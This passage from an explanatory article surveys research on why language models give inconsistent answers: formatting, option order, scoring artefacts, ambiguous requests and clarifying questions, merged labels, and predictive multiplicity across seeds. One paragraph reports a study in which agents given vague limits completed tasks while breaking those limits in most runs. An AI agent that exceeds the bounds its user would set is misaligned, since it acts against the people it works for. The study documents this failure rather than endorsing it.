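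Kang and colleagues then measured how differences in format relate to Llama 3.1 8B's internal vectors, and how those vectors relate to its answers. They counted the details, from zero to three, on which two formats differ. The more details differed, the further apart the vectors were, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.92 across tasks. The further apart the vectors were, the less often the answers agreed, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.64. Both relationships were strongest in the middle layers. The last-layer vector still contained information about spaces and capitals, since a simple classifier could use just four numbers summarising it to identify which of the eight formats a prompt had used, with over 99% accuracy.

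Kang and colleagues report each of these correlations from the layer where it was strongest, which somewhat overstates them. The correlations fit the proposed chain but don't prove that the internal distance causes the disagreement. The experiment that forced the distance to zero gives some support for a causal link, but in smaller models.

Each of the three details changed about 10% or 11% of answers on average, but which one had the largest effect varied almost at random between tasks, models and styles of prompt. A company therefore can't make its complaint sorter stable just by deleting one space from the prompt.

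Kang and colleagues also showed three graduate students 80 true-or-false questions in each of the eight formats. One student never changed an answer, and another changed answers on 1.3% of the questions. The third changed answers on 16.3%, but on 23.8% when the format stayed the same, so inattention is a more likely cause than format. GPT-4o's conflict share on these questions was 6%. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because a person can remember their earlier answers to the same question and the model can't.

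### How a prompt signals which task is meant

Some effects of wording are not random, because a model can infer its task only from the prompt. Besides the instructions that changed models' labels and choice of evidence, Kim and colleagues tested instructions that changed the type of problem a question appeared to be. They gave models questions that require facts from several documents, and presented the same question as one to answer directly, as a search for supporting facts, as a search for a connecting link, or as a comparison. The framing changed how consistent the answers were with the supporting facts the models chose.

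Formatting can carry this kind of signal too. Many prompts include a few solved examples, and the model has to infer from the layout where one ends and the next begins. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between the examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, the gap between the best and worst separator was 18.3 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. The choice of separator could put any of the three models in first place. On commonsense questions, the gap was larger for Llama 3.1 70B (40 points) than for the 8B version (29.1).

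GPT-4o had the widest gap, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?". But its average over all 30 separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A score of 33% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but it does not show a lack of knowledge, because GPT-4o answered most of the questions correctly with other separators. The question mark probably obscured where the examples ended or led to replies in a form that the scoring did not accept.

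Two further results support the idea that separators act as signals. When the prompt named its separator, Qwen2.5 7B gained 14.2 points on MMLU. In a task of looking up entries in a small dictionary, good separators were associated with more attention to the relevant tokens. Attention is the mechanism by which a network weighs some tokens more heavily than others when it updates a vector.

### Words that are already in the context

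Language models also tend to give a token a higher probability once it has appeared in the context, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Researchers call this contextual entrainment. It often helps with predicting text, the task the models are trained on, because a letter that mentions a refund once is likely to mention it again.

The same tendency can bias the result of a classification prompt. If the company's instructions contain four examples labeled "routine" and one labeled "urgent", the model may slightly favor "routine" on every message, enough to decide a near tie. Entrainment might also have contributed to GPT-5.4's wrong sum in the pseudo-word experiment, since the wrong number, 19, was already in the context when the model did the calculation. The experiment did not test this explanation, and a simple arithmetic error would look the same.

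### Option order and familiar names

Multiple-choice questions make such biases easy to measure, because a tester can reorder the options without changing their meaning. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 versions of open models this way on 12 benchmarks. It asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so each option appeared once under each letter.

One multiple-choice question asked whether a radiator gives off heat, light, solar or electrical energy. Phi-3-mini chose A in all four orders of the options, so it was correct only in the original order, where A was "heat". In the other three, where A was "electrical", "solar" and "light", it gave A 56%, 56% and 68% of the probability and "heat" 44%, 44% and 32%. The model evidently had some tendency towards "heat", but a stronger one towards the first letter.

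Ok and colleagues show that a common measure of letter bias combines two different things. The measure looks at how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters. A question whose answer never changes lands once on every letter over a full rotation, so it adds nothing to the unevenness. All of it comes from questions whose answers change:

letter bias = conflict share × positional skew

Letter bias here is the standard deviation, across letters, of each letter's share of all answers. Positional skew is the same measure for only the questions whose answers change. A model that changes its answer on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 has a letter bias of 0.02, the same as a model that changes its answer on 10% with a skew of 0.20. Letter bias alone therefore doesn't show that the first model is unreliable on four times as many questions.

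The two parts also seem to have different causes. Whether an answer can change depends largely on how close the two leading options are in probability, and answers changed mainly where the gap was small. In a random pair of questions, one whose answer changes and one whose answer doesn't, the first has the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The skew followed the model's general preference for particular letters, which affects which option an answer changes to. When Ok and colleagues divided out an estimate of that preference, on questions with at least three options, the skew fell by about a third. The conflict share hardly moved, because about 3.5% of questions stopped changing but another 2.7% started.

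Order can even outweigh facts a model can produce. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. The comparisons covered ten subjects, including city populations, mountain heights and the hotness of peppers. Ranking the items by the models' own figures would have given more correct answers than the models' direct comparisons did.

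Lehmann and colleagues tested whether three cues influenced the answers alongside the model's own figures: which name came first, which was more famous, and which was closer in general usage to words like "longest". Fame often points to the right answer, since people talk about Mount Everest because it is so high. The researchers therefore selected comparisons in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's figures. They then divided the accuracy when a cue was helpful by the accuracy when it was misleading, so a ratio of 1 means that the cue made no difference.

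Of the three cues (order, fame and word association), order had the largest effect in every model. For Qwen3 1.7B the ratio was almost 2, meaning the model was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model preferred. The ratios for fame were about 1.1 to 1.25, and those for word association were slightly lower. For the models' own figures, the ratio grew with model size and reached about 1.5 in the largest models, which have 32 billion weights. In the smallest models, the cues predicted the choice better than the models' own figures did. Models of every size followed their figures more consistently when they reasoned in writing before answering, probably because the figures were then in the context when they chose.

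### Is prompt sensitivity a measurement artefact?

Su and colleagues recount the best-known early result, from Sclar, Choi and colleagues in 2024, who found that formatting alone could change a model's performance by up to 76 points on some tasks. The models tested are now several generations old, but the work shaped later research, including Kang and colleagues' choice to vary spaces and capitals.

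Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. One common method compares the probabilities of the options as the next piece of text without letting the model write an answer, even if the model would have started with "The answer is". Another searches the reply for an exact string and marks a correct paraphrase as wrong. If a new template changes only how a model phrases its reply, either method can record the change as a loss of knowledge.

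Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates and greedy decoding. They scored the replies in the usual ways, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each reply meant the same as the reference answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under the usual scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the usual scoring already accepted equivalent expressions, the judge made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that rigid scoring produced most of the large swings.

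Some individual answers were still unstable. In the paper's own check, human graders marked one model's answers to 50 questions for each benchmark, under all 12 templates. The table gives the share of questions that the model got right under some templates and wrong under others.

| Benchmark | Model | Questions whose correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 12% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 14% |
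| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 20% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 32% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 34% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Gemma 2 | 48% |
| **All six** | | **27%** |

Hua and colleagues conclude from these results that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is defensible for ARC-Challenge. A question counts as changed if even one of its 12 results differs, and if Gemma 2 was right about 90% of the time on the sampled questions, as it was on the whole test, the reported agreement implies that two random templates gave the same result in roughly 96% of cases. The conclusion is harder to defend for GPQA-Diamond, where nearly half of the questions changed. The table also leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Rigid scoring cannot explain the variation that remains, because people judged these answers by their meaning.

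The objection weakens some of the other evidence. Ok and colleagues' results for open models rest mainly on the probabilities of the option letters, one of the methods Hua and colleagues criticise. Some of the patterns held when Ok and colleagues also had the models write out their answers, but the exact share of answers that change could differ in ordinary use. The largest gaps in the separator study may also be partly due to correct answers that were marked wrong because they took an unexpected form.

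Calling a format error an artefact also assumes that a person will read the reply. If the company's software accepts only "urgent" or "routine", it can't use the reply "This needs attention today", even though that reply is sensible. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a chronic lung disease. When the prompt's vocabulary was changed, the model still named the right disease but used the wrong field names in its structured reply, which could break a program that expected the original ones. When the sentence structure was changed, the model named a different condition, fluid in the lungs.

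The study's totals can't show how often rewording changed the medical advice, because it is unclear whether a valid response had to be correct. The study tested five models on 100 medical exam questions, and the share of valid responses fell from 98–99% with the original prompts to 96% with changed words and 93–95% with changed sentence structure. The definition of a valid response doesn't include correctness, but in the worked example, a wrong diagnosis counts as a failure. The conclusion describes a similar fall as a loss of accuracy, although the table of results has no accuracy scores.

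Randomness between runs can also make a model look sensitive to wording or format, and this matters more for recent commercial models. Ok and colleagues gave three of them about 500 MMLU questions with the options in different orders, and also repeated one order exactly. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.6% of answers changed when the order changed and 1.7% when it stayed the same. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.7% and 6.2%. Only GPT-6 Luna's answers changed clearly more often after reordering, at 21.0% against 16.8%. Without the exact repeats, a tester would have attributed all of these changes to option order. The study tested only reordering, on fairly easy questions, so it doesn't show how much these models' answers depend on paraphrases, typing errors or a long conversation.

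## What does a model do when a request has several readings?

The question "How many orders did Pell place in March 2025?" has one right reading, so if a model gives two different answers, at least one is wrong. The request "List our best customers last year" has six readings, because "best" could refer to revenue, profit or number of orders, and "last year" could mean the calendar year or the company's fiscal year. Nothing in the request rules out any of the six.

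Suppose the fiscal year ran from April 2025 to March 2026. Northgate placed one huge order in February 2025, Harlow bought steadily at high margins, and Pell placed hundreds of small orders. The top customer then depends on the reading:

| | Calendar year 2025 | Fiscal year 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| **Revenue** | Northgate | Harlow |
| **Profit** | Harlow | Harlow |
| **Number of orders** | Pell | Pell |

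Each of these is a correct answer to something the manager might have meant. The choice of year matters only if the manager meant revenue, so not every missing detail in a request affects the answer.

A model that always ranks by revenue gives consistent results, but its list will be wrong every time for a manager who meant profit. Analysing a whole dataset involves many more choices like the one between revenue and profit. Details missing from a request are a separate problem from the gaps in training data that let equally accurate models disagree.

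### Guessing what the prompt leaves out

A request can also omit a requirement. A developer who builds a travel assistant may not think to mention that it should remind people about visas. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied 60 such requirements in *What Prompts Don't Say*, 20 for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions). They collected the requirements from published prompts, brainstorming and analysis of models' errors, and kept those that at least one of three people considered important. In the main experiment, each prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements, and they checked the outputs against all 20.

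Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models satisfied it by an average of 22.6%. But in 41.1% of cases, the models satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They guessed formatting requirements, such as starting with a summary, most often (70.7%), probably because post-training teaches these habits for every task. They guessed requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about bad weather, less often (22.9%).

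The guesses also varied between models and prompts. The reasoning model o3-mini guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements, about a fifth more than Llama 3.3 70B. When a requirement was unstated, success on it varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as when it was stated.

After updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to produce output that was easy to skim. A developer who relied on skimmable output would have received it less often, even with the same prompt.

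Stating every requirement to avoid ambiguity can make models follow each one less reliably. Models satisfied 98.7% of requirements when each was stated alone. With 19 in the same prompt, the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some requirements conflicted, but models also did worse on others that had no obvious conflict. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

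An automatic search for the requirements most worth stating raised Llama's average by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, which improved by 8.7 points, while code explanations improved by 1.9 and travel advice by 0.7. These models are old, and newer ones may handle long lists of requirements better.

### Ten samples, one reading

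One way to look for an unclear request is to run it several times and see whether the answers differ. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this idea on versions of MBPP, a set of short Python problems, whose descriptions other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 32B each wrote ten programs per task at temperature 0.8. If all ten programs gave the same outputs on the same test inputs, Richter and Papadakis counted them as following one reading.

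Unclear tasks produced more varied programs on average. For Claude, two randomly chosen programs were 2.79 times as likely to differ on a random test input when the task was underspecified as when it was the original. But all ten programs followed the same reading on 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of defect.

One of the original MBPP tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text, without defining "maximum". Claude's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, while the task's tests expected the largest whole number. The models consistently followed one reading and failed the tests on 23% to 55% of the underspecified MBPP tasks, compared with just over 10% of the original tasks.

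Like the conflict share, this result depends on the number of samples, and ten can easily miss a reading that the model sometimes follows. To be 95% confident that other readings occur less than 1% of the time, a tester would need about 300 matching samples, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Doing this for Claude on the 378 MBPP tasks would cost over $391.

Repeated sampling shows which readings of a request a model tends to choose, but more samples won't reveal a reading that the model never follows. Ten runs might all rank customers by revenue even though the manager meant profit, so agreement among samples doesn't show that the request was clear.

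Systems that ask the user a question only when samples disagree have the same weakness. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a system with GPT-4.1 mini. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% for the original descriptions. On 23.0% of the tasks, the system never asked a question because the first ten programs agreed on a wrong solution.

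The researchers' answer key accepts only the original reading, so some programs counted as wrong even though they fit the altered description. This fairly tests whether users get what they wanted, but not whether the models made mistakes. Models can also be consistently wrong because they lack skill. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, models were consistently wrong on 18% to 32% of the original tasks, and removing information barely changed this. The defects in the descriptions were also artificial, so the percentages may not apply to requests people actually write.

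### How merged labels can teach a single reading

Training data may partly explain why models settle on one reading. Suppose three employees label old complaints for the company's sorter. Two mark a polite message about rent as urgent, and the third marks it as routine. Developers usually keep only the majority label, so the message enters the training data as urgent, with no record of the disagreement.

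A common training method gives the model a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that it assigns to the recorded label. If that label is "urgent", the penalty keeps shrinking until p reaches 1. If the record kept the two-to-one split, the penalty would be

−(2/3) log p − (1/3) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p is 2/3. A model sees many similar messages, and the majority won't choose "urgent" for all of them, but merging still exaggerates the majority's view. If each employee independently has a two in three chance of choosing "urgent", a majority of three will choose it 74% of the time. With a very large panel, this figure approaches 100%.

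Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined this problem in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labeled by three people as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. They also highlighted the words behind their decisions. On posts where they split only between hate speech and offensive, 58.2% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels had highlighted largely the same words. This suggests that many annotators noticed the same things but drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places.

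A small language model trained on the majority labels got 80.1% of the undisputed posts right and 57.9% of the disputed ones. When it was wrong about posts on the border between offensive and hateful, its average confidence was still 0.71. Training on the split labels reduced this to 0.65, and modelling each annotator separately reduced it to 0.50, but neither improved accuracy on the disputed posts. That accuracy is hard to interpret, though, because answers are scored against the majority label, so the minority's answer counts as wrong.

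Collecting more labels may not settle such disagreements. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, cites earlier research in which disagreement about whether one sentence supports another persisted as more people gave ratings.

The evidence that merged labels affect chatbots is indirect. Post-training often combines people's conflicting preferences between responses into a single reward. Muhumuza and colleagues hypothesize that this could also make models too certain, but they tested only one dataset and one type of model.

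### Do models notice the ambiguity and ask?

Models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but answer it anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous. When asked to answer the questions instead, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it may be smaller than these figures suggest, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous.

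Newer models also tend to guess. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in conversations with a simulated user who had one reading in mind. They expanded 1,142 ambiguous factual questions into 3,649 readings and ran a separate conversation for each reading. A model that always picks one reading and answers without asking can match the user's reading in at most 1,142 / 3,649 = 31.3% of conversations. GPT-5.4 completed 31.8% of its conversations without a wrong assumption or a needless question, and Claude completed 30.5%, about what guessing would achieve.

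Both models also usually guessed when writing database queries or drawing charts, the tasks most like listing the best customers. But the test gives rare readings the same weight as common ones, so it overstates how often a sensible guess would disappoint a real user.

Asking questions can help agents, models that use software tools to carry out a series of actions. In *LHAW* (2026), removing information from the instructions for one set of tasks cut Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 100% to 47%, and letting it ask questions raised the rate to 78%. The timing of the questions also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes 30 steps to build a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters.

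In one experiment, clarifying the goal a tenth of the way through a task raised the chance of at least one success in three attempts from 0.40 to 0.78. Clarifying it halfway through raised the chance to only 0.44. When the models could decide whether to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first questions from GPT-5.2 and Claude came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, too late to help much if the goal was unclear.

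The software that runs an agent also affects how often the agent asks for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 families with four such programs. When instructions were vague or incomplete, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs under three of the programs and in 26.6% under the fourth.

The agents rarely asked about the limits on what they were allowed to do. When the instructions left those limits vague, the agents still completed 72.3% of tasks, close to the 77.0% with full instructions, but the share of runs that respected the limits fell from 98.7% to 46.6%. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to every question the agents asked would have raised that share only to 50.8%. An agent that can finish the task has little reason to ask, even if it is about to do something the user would have forbidden.

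### The case against asking too often

A model that asks about every ambiguity soon becomes tiresome. When Dutta, Kumar and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it noticed an ambiguity in a factual question, wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, conversations became more than twice as long, and final accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. Asking worked better for charts, where the share of conversations with neither a wrong assumption nor a needless question rose from 19.9% to 29.6%, probably because a table's columns limit what can be unclear.

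Whether a question is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong guess. If p is the chance that the model's best guess is right, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of asking, then asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) · L > c

assuming that the user's reply settles the matter. Suppose a wrong customer list wastes an hour and a question takes a minute. If the model's guess has a 70% chance of being right, guessing wastes 18 minutes on average, so it should ask. At 99%, guessing wastes only 0.6 minutes. If every reading gives the same list, L is zero and there is no reason to ask.

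The drawbacks of asking and of guessing vary between uses. In one test, *CLARA* (2026), a system for querying cancer-genomics data, caught every ambiguity that affected a result but needlessly interrupted 13 queries. A machine-learning alternative interrupted far less often but missed one ambiguity that affected a result. In medical research, avoiding one silent error may justify 13 interruptions. Some questions are unnecessary, however. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a small model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions about software tasks matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions.

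Even good questions can make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Half answered two questions before they saw each recommendation. These participants felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They were more likely to accept an error if it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. The recommendations followed the preferences they had just given, which may have made the rest of each recommendation look more reliable.

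A model can also show the readings instead of asking. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to give one response that lists the possible readings with an answer for each. For the customer list, the model could show separate rankings by revenue, profit and number of orders, and note that using the fiscal year changes the leader only in the revenue ranking. This works well with six readings, but it would be impractical for a travel assistant with dozens of unstated requirements.

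## Why do models trained on the same data disagree on new cases?

Suppose the company trains a very simple complaint sorter that looks at only two features of a message. Feature m is 1 if the message mentions money and 0 if it doesn't, and feature d does the same for a deadline. In the training data m and d are always equal. The label is 1 (urgent) when both are 1, and 0 (routine) when both are 0. The rules "use m", "use d" and "average m and d" therefore all fit the data perfectly, as does any rule of the form

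score = w · m + (1 − w) · d

Now a customer mentions money but no deadline, so m = 1 and d = 0. The rule "use m" gives a score of 1, "use d" gives 0, and averaging m and d gives 0.5. A million more training messages of the same kind wouldn't show which rule is right, because m and d would be equal in all of them.

Training still has to end with one rule. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes the weights a little to reduce the error. Since m and d are equal in every example, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. If both weights start at 0, they end at 0.5 each, and the new message scores 0.5. If the weight on m starts at 0.6 and the weight on d at 0, they end at 0.8 and 0.2, and the new message scores 0.8. The random seed usually sets the starting weights and therefore determines the score.

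The same problem occurs outside neural networks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a new epidemic. In a standard model, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A β of 0.5 with a D of 4 gives a growth rate of 0.25 per day, and so does a β of 0.35 with a D of 10. Early case counts can't distinguish these settings. But at the peak, about 15% of the population would be infected at once with the four-day period, and about 36% with the ten-day period.

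### Underspecified training and predictive multiplicity

Let R(f) be the average error of model f on new data of the same kind as the training data. The models that are nearly as good as the best one form the set

F* = { f : R(f) ≤ R(best) + ε }

where ε is a small tolerance. Training is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. Ordinary testing can't choose between them, because it only estimates R(f). Predictive multiplicity means that two members f and g give different predictions, f(x) ≠ g(x), for some case x. Researchers often call F* a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

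Ganesh and colleagues define multiplicity more broadly in their review of the research. Two models show multiplicity if they are similar on every measure used to select a model but differ on some other measure that matters, such as fairness, complexity or the explanation for a prediction.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) uses "predictive multiplicity" for models that disagree on data like the training data, and "underspecification" for models that agree on such data but differ on other data. For example, if birds in the training photographs always appear in front of trees, one model can learn the shape of a bird and another can learn the trees. The two models will agree on similar photographs but disagree on a photograph of a bird in a street.

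By these definitions, the toy sorter is underspecified but shows no predictive multiplicity, because its rules give the same result whenever m and d are equal. The two sorters that each label 92% of test messages correctly show predictive multiplicity because they can label the same ordinary message differently.

The seed is only one of the choices that pick a model from F*:

- **Data order.** Each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced, so shuffling the examples can lead to a different model.
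- **Architecture.** The design of a network makes some patterns easier to learn than others.
- **Preprocessing.** A developer who notices that m and d are identical may delete one column to save space, which forces the sorter to use the other.
- **Stopping point.** Suppose the weights on m and d start at 0.1 and 0. Full training takes them to 0.55 and 0.45, so the new message is urgent. If training stops at 0.45 and 0.35, the sorter still labels every training message correctly with a threshold of 0.5, but the new message becomes routine.

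Genetics has a real version of the toy case. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so researchers building a risk score usually keep one variant from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues made 1,000 scores for eye pressure, choosing different variants from the same clusters. The scores performed about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their performance varied much more on participants classed as non-British. A score's performance in one group was only weakly related to its performance in the other (rank correlation 0.135).

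### What changing the seed did to image models

D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed. They tested the copies on ordinary photographs, on artificially damaged ones, and on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. They repeated the tests with 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, which started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the last phase of training.

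The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on damaged ones. BiT was far more accurate on every test, but its copies still varied in accuracy.

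Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of this increase is expected, because models that make more errors have more opportunities to disagree. But accuracy on ObjectNet also varied more between copies than it would if errors fell randomly among them (p = 0.002), while the variation on ordinary photographs was consistent with chance (p = 0.20).

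The medical experiment used ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Again, the copies differed only in their random starting weights in the last phase of training. The researchers tested them on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The copies' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on these images than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but this difference is unlikely to explain the greater variation (p = 0.007).

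Two of the copies also gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera. A hospital that bought such a camera couldn't have predicted from the standard test which copy would work well with it.

Some failures on new data have causes other than underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so the most accurate model for that data had to use them. Retraining it with another seed would probably produce the same fault. When training is underspecified, some of the retrained models have a fault that others lack, even though all of them do equally well on the standard test.

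### A clinical study of 1,500 models

D'Amour and colleagues mostly looked at data that differed from the training data. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured disagreement on ordinary medical test images. Their five datasets covered abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they trained 50 copies of each of four network designs, or 1,000 models in total. They trained another 500 to compare network sizes. Within each group of 50, only the starting weights of the last layer differed.

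With a model design called ConvNeXt, at least one of the 50 copies disagreed with the others on 1.2% of blood cell images, the lowest rate. The highest rate was 50%, on breast ultrasounds with a design called EfficientNet-B2.

Those figures are conflict shares, and a typical pair of models disagrees much less often. The study cites a result that links disagreement to error. Suppose that 80% of the copies call a group of ultrasounds malignant, and that 80% of those ultrasounds really are malignant. A randomly chosen copy is then wrong with probability

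0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

and two randomly chosen copies disagree with exactly the same probability. If the copies' votes match the true rates in this way on every group of images, average disagreement equals average error. The EfficientNet-B2 copies were right on 88.5% of ultrasounds on average, so two of them should disagree on roughly 11.5%. For a patient in that group, the diagnosis depends on which copy the hospital happened to install.

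Lockfisch and colleagues call the copies equally valid because, in all but two cases, the confidence intervals for their accuracy overlapped with the best copy's. This standard is lenient when the test is small, and the ultrasound test had only 156 images. The best ResNet-50 copy was wrong on 9.6% of them, and another copy would have had to be wrong on 21.8% to count as different.

A test that compares models image by image is more sensitive. On CT scans, 67% of the other ConvNeXt copies were indistinguishable by this test from the one the researchers had tuned first, but only 12% were indistinguishable from the best copy. The second figure exaggerates the differences, because the researchers picked the best copy after seeing the results. Still, some copies were probably a little better than others, even if a developer would have had trouble identifying them in advance. Copies that did well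 on the validation images, which developers use to choose between models, often did worse on the test images.

The study also compared two sizes of EfficientNet, B0 with 5.3 million weights and B4 with 19.5 million. In theory, a larger network could fit the data in more ways, so its copies could disagree more. In the table of results, an image is stable if all 50 copies give the same answer, whether or not it is right.

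| Dataset | Accuracy, B0 | Accuracy, B4 | Net change in stable images | Images that became stable or unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 points | 1.9% |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 points | 5.4% |
| Retinal scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 points | 14.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 points | 5.2% |
| Breast ultrasounds | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 points | 30.8% |

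The larger network's copies agreed more often where it was clearly more accurate, but overall stability hardly changed where accuracy was similar. Overall stability, like average accuracy, hides opposing changes in individual cases. For breast ultrasounds, the share of stable images rose by 12.8 points, but 30.8% of images changed status, which means that about 22% became stable and 9% became unstable. A hospital that switched to the larger network would get more consistent results overall, but less consistent results for some patients. The comparison covers only one family of networks, so it doesn't show that larger models are more stable in general.

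Lockfisch and colleagues grouped two, five or ten copies into an ensemble that answers only if all its members agree and otherwise leaves the case to a doctor. In most combinations of dataset and design, different ensembles agreed with each other more often than single models did, and a larger share of their answers was correct. The main exceptions were two of the designs on breast ultrasounds, where stability fell.

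The drawback is that some patients get no automatic answer. If 90% of all copies would call a scan benign, ten randomly chosen copies will all call it benign only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The choice of copies therefore still affects whether this patient gets an automatic answer or sees a doctor, though that is safer than letting it determine the diagnosis. Ensembles also can't detect errors that every copy makes. The copies consistently misclassified some of the chest X-rays, and unanimous agreement would have made those errors look trustworthy.

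### Other reasons why two models disagree

In all these experiments the copies had the same training data, so the data can't explain why they disagreed. If two hospitals train models on their own patients, the models may disagree because the patients differ. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish predictive multiplicity from variance, which is how much a model's predictions depend on the sample of data. Two commercial chatbots usually differ in data, architecture and post-training, so it's hard to tell which of these caused a disagreement between them.

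Post-training also adds new data and goals, so it can change a model's answers even if the original training was not underspecified. Instability rose during Olmo 3's post-training, and researchers have found that post-training can also make a model fail on items it previously got right, which they count as negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) counts negative flips in models trained to decline unanswerable questions, because such models may also start to decline questions they used to answer correctly.

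Adding categories to a classifier can have a similar effect. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), new categories can shrink the margins on existing ones, and protecting those margins can make the model worse at the new categories.

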